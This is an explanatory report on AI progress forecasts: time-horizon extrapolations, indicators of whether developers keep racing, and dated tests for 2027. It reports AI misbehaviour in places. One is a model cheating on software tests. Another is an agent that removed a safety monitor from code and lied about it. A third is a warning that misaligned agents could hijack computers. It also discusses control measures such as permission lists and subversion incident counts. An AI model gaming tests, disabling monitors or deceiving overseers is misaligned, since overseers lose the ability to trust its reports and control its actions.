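The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which surveys experts and forecasters with strong track records, gives much later dates. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If it does arrive by then, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. The definition is demanding, requiring AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute warned that its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks, so these dates may be too late.

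Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing" from 2027, according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his essays on AI and compute. Events in 2026 therefore can't refute his forecast. He expects the slowdown because developers have already rapidly increased the compute they use for reinforcement learning and for reasoning before answering, and further increases will be very expensive. *METR Time Horizons* also expected growth to slow for this reason in 2026 or 2027, yet still gave a median of three years to artificial general intelligence.

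In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish inventing a capability from building products with it and from getting organisations to change how they work. They expect the last step to take decades. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines around it. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, similarly argues that companies won't hand over control to AI agents just because the agents set a new record for autonomy.

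This is a strong reason to expect the wider economy to change slowly, but weaker evidence about capabilities in 2030, because AI developers adopt their own tools almost immediately. Slow adoption elsewhere could still hold back capabilities by reducing the revenue that pays for the next models.

### Which forecasts assume that nobody slows down

The AI Futures Project's forecasts since August assume that developers go as fast as technically feasible. Before that, the project had not settled whether to allow for government intervention, so part of the change in its forecasts since January may reflect the new assumption rather than new evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when general intelligence would arrive in the real world, so its dates already account for the possibility of a slowdown.

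| Forecast | Event | Date | Assumes no deliberate slowdown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | Yes |
| OpenAI's target | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Not stated, but a long pause would delay it |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | General intelligence, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | No |
| Toby Ord | Progress slows appreciably | From 2027 | Not needed, since he expects technical limits to slow it |

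Comparing the two kinds of forecast requires a conversion. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone an 80% chance by the end of 2030 if nobody slows down and 40% if somebody does. If the monthly chance of interruption is between 0.5% and 1%, the race has about a 70% chance of continuing uninterrupted for those four years. The averaged probability is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 40%, or 68%. The possibility of a slowdown therefore lowers the forecast by 12 percentage points, far too little to explain the difference between 2027 and 2050. Most of that difference comes from the definitions and from disagreement about how fast the technology can improve.

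Assuming that nobody slows down is also different from looking only at futures in which nobody happens to. Suppose fast and slow technical progress are equally likely, and governments impose a slowdown in 40% of the fast cases and 10% of the slow ones. Only 40% of the futures without a slowdown are then fast, because alarming progress provokes governments to act. A forecaster who wants to know what developers could achieve at full speed should keep the original 50% probability of fast progress.

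### From 16 hours to a working month

In March 2026 Claude Mythos Preview's 50% time horizon was at least 16 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, or 10.4 times as long, which takes 3.4 doublings. A working year of 2,000 hours takes seven. Extending the trend from March 2026 gives these dates:

| Length of task | Doublings from 16 hours | Four months per doubling | Seven months per doubling |
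|---|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | 1.3 | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| Working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | May 2027 | March 2028 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | July 2028 | April 2030 |

Recent results allow a rough check of the first row. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information as reporting that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, released in September, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. These figures fit the four-month column better than the seven-month one. However, the report is secondhand, and METR had added longer tasks to its tests, so the new results are not strictly comparable with the 16-hour figure.

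The starting value of 16 hours is very uncertain. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon ranged from 11 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the model's cheating. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates 87 hours for Mythos Preview by converting its capability score into a horizon. Starting from 87 hours instead of 16 would make every date in the four-month column about ten months earlier.

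A 50% success rate is also too low for most work that nobody checks. Naam puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at four hours. That is 5.4 doublings short of a working month, which the horizon would reach around January 2028 if it doubled every four months, or around May 2029 if it doubled every seven. The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons varies a lot by model. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

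Lee explains that real work is harder than the tests because its goals can change and people may disagree about whether it was done well. At OpenAI, agents succeeded in October at 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which suggests a 50% horizon of around two hours. Going from two hours to a working month takes 6.4 doublings, so AI would reach a one-month horizon around the end of 2028 if the horizon doubles every four months, or the middle of 2030 if it doubles every seven.

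OpenAI's figures do show rapid improvement, though. Agents succeeded at 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, so the length of task they could complete at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. Naam finds much slower growth at 80% success, so agents may be improving faster on long tasks they sometimes complete than on short ones they complete reliably.

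AI may improve at a different rate on tasks that depend on judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such tasks, including choosing what to research next, because software cannot easily score the results. An AI that could finish a month of well-specified programming might still need people to decide what it should program.

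Time horizons become harder to interpret as tasks get longer. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* suggests that beyond about 20 hours, the time one person needs may no longer match the time a large team needs. Routine work that would take one person a year but 50 people only a week may be easier for AI than a year-long problem that can't be divided. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) predicts that time horizons will stop being very meaningful once the 80% horizon passes a month. Based on the dates above, that would happen between January 2028 and May 2029, so the chart could not show how capable AI had become by 2030.

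## What observations would confirm or refute the forecast

The speed of AI progress in a single year would not show whether the race had stopped or continued. If the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 10 points in 2027 instead of 15, the cause could be a new law or a shortage of memory chips. If it rose by 20, developers might still have been obeying a limit that kept it from rising by 25.

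Agreements are also a poor guide to how fast AI would advance. By Gould and Bostock's figures, a legally required 60-day wait would interrupt the race but barely slow AI progress.

A common limit on every leading developer would refute the forecast of an uninterrupted race as soon as it took effect. The forecast about speed assumes there is no such limit, so it would no longer apply from that day. If someone predicted 15 points a year without a slowdown, and progress was 9 points a year under a new law that imposed such a limit, the prediction was not necessarily wrong.

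### Indicators to watch

For this table, the forecast is that the race continues and that capabilities grow at least as fast as they have since 2024. The cut-offs are judgements, so forecasters can choose others, but they should do so before the evidence arrives.

| About | Indicator | Who measures it, and how often | Supports the forecast | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Rivals match Anthropic's training delay | Developers announce delays when they choose | No leading rival postpones a comparable run | All of them do, and evaluators confirm it |
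| Race | A common limit gets a number and an auditor | Developers or governments publish the terms, on no schedule | Proposals still lack a threshold or a verifier | Every leading developer accepts binding terms that have both |
| Race | A waiting period becomes law | Congress publishes every vote | No bill passes | A law covers every leading developer |
| Race | Time from the end of training to use in research | Developers know it for each model, and evaluators could report it | 14 days or less at most developers | 60 days or more at all of them |
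| Race | Share of compute given to capability research | Developers track it constantly but rarely publish it | The share holds steady or rises | The share and the total both fall at every leading developer |
| Speed | Slope of capability indices | Epoch AI for public models, at each release; METR for unreleased ones, when it has access | 15 points a year or more | 8 points a year or fewer |
| Speed | Outside audits of research acceleration | METR, once so far at Anthropic | Another audit finds a doubling, especially at a second company | A repeat audit finds a speed-up of 1.3 or less |
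| Speed | Spending plans | Listed companies, every quarter | Planned investment keeps growing quickly | Companies cut their plans or hold them flat |

Of the race indicators, only binding terms or a law would settle the question. The others make an interruption more or less likely.

### Reading the race indicators

A rival matches Anthropic's delay if it postpones a comparable pretraining run by at least six weeks and gives the run's original start date. Model releases are poor evidence of whether a rival has done so. The last of Google's autumn Gemini models came out 12 days before Amodei announced the delay, so it doesn't show how Google responded. If Google did postpone its next run, outsiders would notice only months later, when a model failed to appear, and they could easily mistake the delay for ordinary lateness.

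Matching delays would still be unilateral pauses, but they would show that developers hold back when a rival does, which makes a binding agreement more likely.

The search for a common limit is at an early stage. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) notes that neither Pachocki's post proposing one nor TechCrunch's report on it mentions another developer agreeing. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman described to his staff three pacing proposals the industry had discussed, and predicts that OpenAI will find it hard to get every frontier developer to agree.

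Progress would probably come in stages. A second developer might start publishing the same measurement, then several might name a threshold, and finally they might agree on who checks it and what happens to a developer that crosses it. Only the last stage could produce a common limit. Altman also wants developers to agree on how to evaluate powerful models and challenge the safety case for each one by the time it is first used, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. That would be useful but would not by itself limit how fast capabilities grow.

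The time from the end of training to internal use would be fairly easy to report. METR already has rough dates for several of Anthropic's unreleased models, and an evaluator could publish the number of days without revealing anything about how the models work. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has pushed back the full internal deployment of one frontier model, but a few researchers can use a model to improve its successor long before the whole company has it. The count should therefore end when anyone first uses the model for capability research.

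The share of compute a developer uses for research can mislead unless the developer also reports its total compute. Suppose a company uses 40% of its 100,000 chips for research. If it doubles its stock and cuts the research share to 30%, it appears to be holding back, but the number of chips doing research has risen from 40,000 to 60,000.

### Reading the speed indicators

Forecasters should wait about a year before drawing conclusions from the capability index. Suppose each score could be off by up to 2 points. After six months, growth of 15 points a year and growth of 8 points a year differ by only 3.5 points, and errors in the first and last scores could hide that difference. After a year they differ by 7 points, more than these errors could explain.

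Whether an audit finds progress "twice as fast" depends on the baseline it uses. METR's baseline began in March 2024. Anthropic's policy sets its threshold at two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year. OpenAI's "High" threshold is a model as useful as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One company could therefore cross its threshold while the other, moving just as fast, had not crossed its own. According to ETV Bharat, McCandlish has promised a report on where Anthropic stands against its own policy. That report would not show how Anthropic compares with OpenAI.

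Companies publish spending plans often, but the plans are better evidence about later years than about the present. A company that orders a data centre in 2027 may not use it until 2028 or 2029. Planned spending can also rise because chips have become more expensive, in which case the money buys less compute than it would have at the old prices.

### Measures of automated research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how much AI research is done by AI and how well people can oversee it. Unlike benchmarks, which show what AI might be able to do, many of these measures track what happens inside a company. Four seem especially useful for forecasting speed.

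One observation that would test the forecast is how a company divides its compute among training, evaluation, experiments, internal use of AI and serving customers. If AI agents are taking over research, internal use should grow faster than customer use. Growth in internal use alone isn't enough to show this, because a growing company uses more compute for everything. Companies already track these figures closely, but publishing them would reveal a lot to competitors, and many companies stopped disclosing even their pretraining compute in 2024.

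Another indicator is the capital share, which is the cost of compute for research divided by all research spending. The share should rise if AI takes over more of the work, but it can also rise without extra automation if compute gets more expensive. For example, a company that spends $7 billion on compute and $3 billion on staff and other costs has a capital share of 70%. If the price of compute rises by half and nothing else changes, the share becomes 10.5/13.5, or 78%. Chan and colleagues suggest reading the share alongside how the company divides its compute, which would show whether the money went to AI assistants or to bigger training runs.

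*Compute efficiency* measures how much less compute a company needs each year to reach a fixed score. It bears directly on how fast AI is advancing, because we would expect a large and lasting increase if AI were finding better methods. However, efficiency can improve while the best achievable score stays the same. A company might halve the compute it needs to score 50% on a test and still be unable to score more than 75%.

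The fourth measure is how researchers spend their time, which software could record by classifying what is on their screens. A shift from writing code to directing and checking AI would be strong evidence of automation, and much better evidence than researchers' own reports of how productive they feel. However, staff might reasonably object to the monitoring.

Research headcount is harder to interpret. A company may shrink its research team because AI has automated some of the work, but until automation is complete, AI can also make each researcher more valuable and give the company a reason to hire. A forecaster who waited for research teams to shrink might notice automation very late.

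Two other measures concern control more than speed. A *permission list* records what AI may do without human approval, such as starting a training run. If the company follows its list, the list would give early warning of the fully automated research that Amodei wants to prevent. Chan and colleagues also want companies to count incidents in which AI tries to subvert research. In October, according to The Vanguard USA, OpenAI disclosed a possible example, in which an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it. A rising count could mean that models are behaving worse, that companies are using more of them, or that monitoring has improved.

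Most of these measures lag behind events, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. The measures can also understate how close a large speed-up is. Suppose research consists of ten equally long tasks, done one after another, and AI does some of them instantly. Automating eight makes research 5 times as fast, and automating nine makes it 10 times as fast. Automating the tenth removes the last human bottleneck, yet it raises the share of automated tasks by 10 percentage points, just as each earlier task did.

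Chan and colleagues recommend that governments collect the more sensitive figures in confidence, possibly publishing only industry totals. Those totals could show whether AI research as a whole was speeding up, but verifying that no single developer was breaking a limit the others were keeping would require figures for each company.

### A worked update

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 75% chance that the race stays uninterrupted until December 2028, slightly below the 78% to 90% estimated earlier. The forecaster also thinks there is a 10% chance that all the leading developers match Anthropic's delay within six months if the race will stay uninterrupted, and a 50% chance if it won't. The forecaster's figures are invented.

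Now imagine 1,000 possible futures. The race continues in 750 of them, and developers match the delay in 75 of those. In the other 250 the race is interrupted, and developers match the delay in 125. Matching therefore happens in 200 futures, and the race continues in 75 of the 200, or 37.5%. In symbols,

P(race continues | matching) = (0.75 × 0.10) / (0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.50) = 0.375.

Matching would lower the probability of an uninterrupted race from above 50% to below it. If six months pass without matching, the race continues in 675 of the remaining 800 futures, so the estimate rises to 84%. The forecaster should make this smaller change too, though it is easy to forget because no event prompts it.

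The size of the update depends on the ratio between the two conditional probabilities, which is one to five here. If matching had a 30% chance even in a continuing race, perhaps because every developer was having security problems, seeing it would lower the estimate only to 64%.

Forecasters should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If a serious cyberattack led developers to delay training and Congress to debate a waiting period, treating the delays and the debate as independent evidence would push the estimated probability of an uninterrupted race too low.

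### What spoils the evidence

The worked update assumes that the forecaster can tell whether a delay is real. Suppose that when developers have not all matched the delay, there is a 20% chance that they all claim they have, for instance by citing safety as the reason for runs that were already late. Claims of matching would then appear in 210 futures where the race continues and 150 where it does not. These claims would lower the estimate only from 75% to 58%, whereas a confirmed match would lower it to 37.5%.

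Embedded evaluators could provide that confirmation if they saw planning documents from before the announcement. Amodei says they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow (Indian Express). Written reports are weaker evidence. Amodei admits that in Anthropic's own risk reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). thezvi doubts that anyone could write requirements for a risk report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game if they wanted to.

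Companies may also have reasons to distort the figures. Chan and colleagues point out that a company that fears regulation could understate how much of its research is done by AI. One trying to impress investors could overstate it. An outsider who does not know which motive is stronger cannot tell whether to adjust the figure up or down.

Unreleased models can distort public estimates of how fast AI is improving, as well as how capable it is. Suppose a developer's best internal model improves by 15 points a year, and the developer goes from releasing models three months after finishing them to releasing them after six. Over that year, the public sees only nine months of improvement, or about 11 points, so progress appears to slow by a quarter even though the internal rate is the same. If the developer later returned to a three-month gap, the public would see about 19 points in a year and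 might think that progress had accelerated.

A developer could remove most of this distortion by regularly publishing a score for its best internal model, along with the date that model finished training. OpenAI's published loss figures include an internal model well ahead of GPT-6.2, as thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

Saturated benchmarks can also make progress appear to slow when it hasn't. Once a model scores 98% on a test, a far better model can score at most two points higher. Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated all of Anthropic's cyber evaluations when the company released it in February 2026, according to Chan and colleagues. Combining many tests into one index postpones the problem, but only while somebody keeps adding harder tests.

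Announcements by listed companies should also count for somewhat less. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic's shares had dipped below their $83 offer price the week before Amodei announced the training delay. That is weak evidence about his motive, since news of a delay could just as easily have frightened shareholders. But a company that benefits from looking cautious is more likely to announce a delay whether or not the race is ending, so the announcement changes the forecast less. Consequences that a company cannot easily fake, such as lost sales or a late model, deserve more weight.

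### Dated tests in 2027

Some of these tests have exact dates, while others depend on when companies usually report.

| When | Test | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Does Anthropic start pretraining its next model? | The delay lasted about as long as planned, and the race continues | Anthropic is accepting a higher cost, but still alone |
| January and February | Do Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest about $1.3 trillion in 2027? | Spending is growing as fast as in 2026 | A figure near 2026's $725 billion would point to slower growth in compute from about 2028 |
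| Around March | Does Anthropic's first annual report as a listed company give dates for the delay? | Outsiders have a statement with legal penalties behind it | They still depend mainly on Amodei's essay |
| 30 May | Have all the leading developers matched the delay within six months? | The estimate in the example falls to 37.5% | It rises to 84% |
| Mid-2027 | Does Claude "lead" more than half of Anthropic's research? | Automation is spreading about as fast as Benjamin Todd's extrapolation implies | The remaining work is probably harder to hand over |
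| March to September | Do AI agents cause damage on the scale Amodei warned about? | Governments become much more likely to impose a limit | The forecast hardly changes |
| November | Is Anthropic still improving its models at twice the old rate, a year after METR's report? | No bottleneck has stopped the faster pace | A bottleneck has appeared, or the gain was temporary |
| 31 December | Has a waiting period become law? | The race is interrupted if the law is in force for every leading developer | The race has survived the new Congress's first year |

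The test from March to September comes from Amodei's September essay. He warned that within six to twelve months, sufficiently powerful misaligned agents could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, according to The Indian Express. He said only that they could do this, so a lack of such attacks by September would not prove him wrong.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January, requires disclosures that could improve the evidence if they show how developers use their newest models internally. The Act taking effect would not itself confirm or refute either forecast.

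Pachocki thinks AI could drive fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, but this prediction will be hard to score. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports his view that AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of OpenAI's 2026 models, so another claim of that kind would add little. Better evidence would be a method discovered by AI that other developers had tested and that greatly reduced the compute needed for a given result.

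The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The definition requires testing AI researchers against the world's best human ones, which no company is likely to do, so forecasters will have to rely on indirect signs, such as AI choosing which experiments to run and starting large training runs without anyone's approval.
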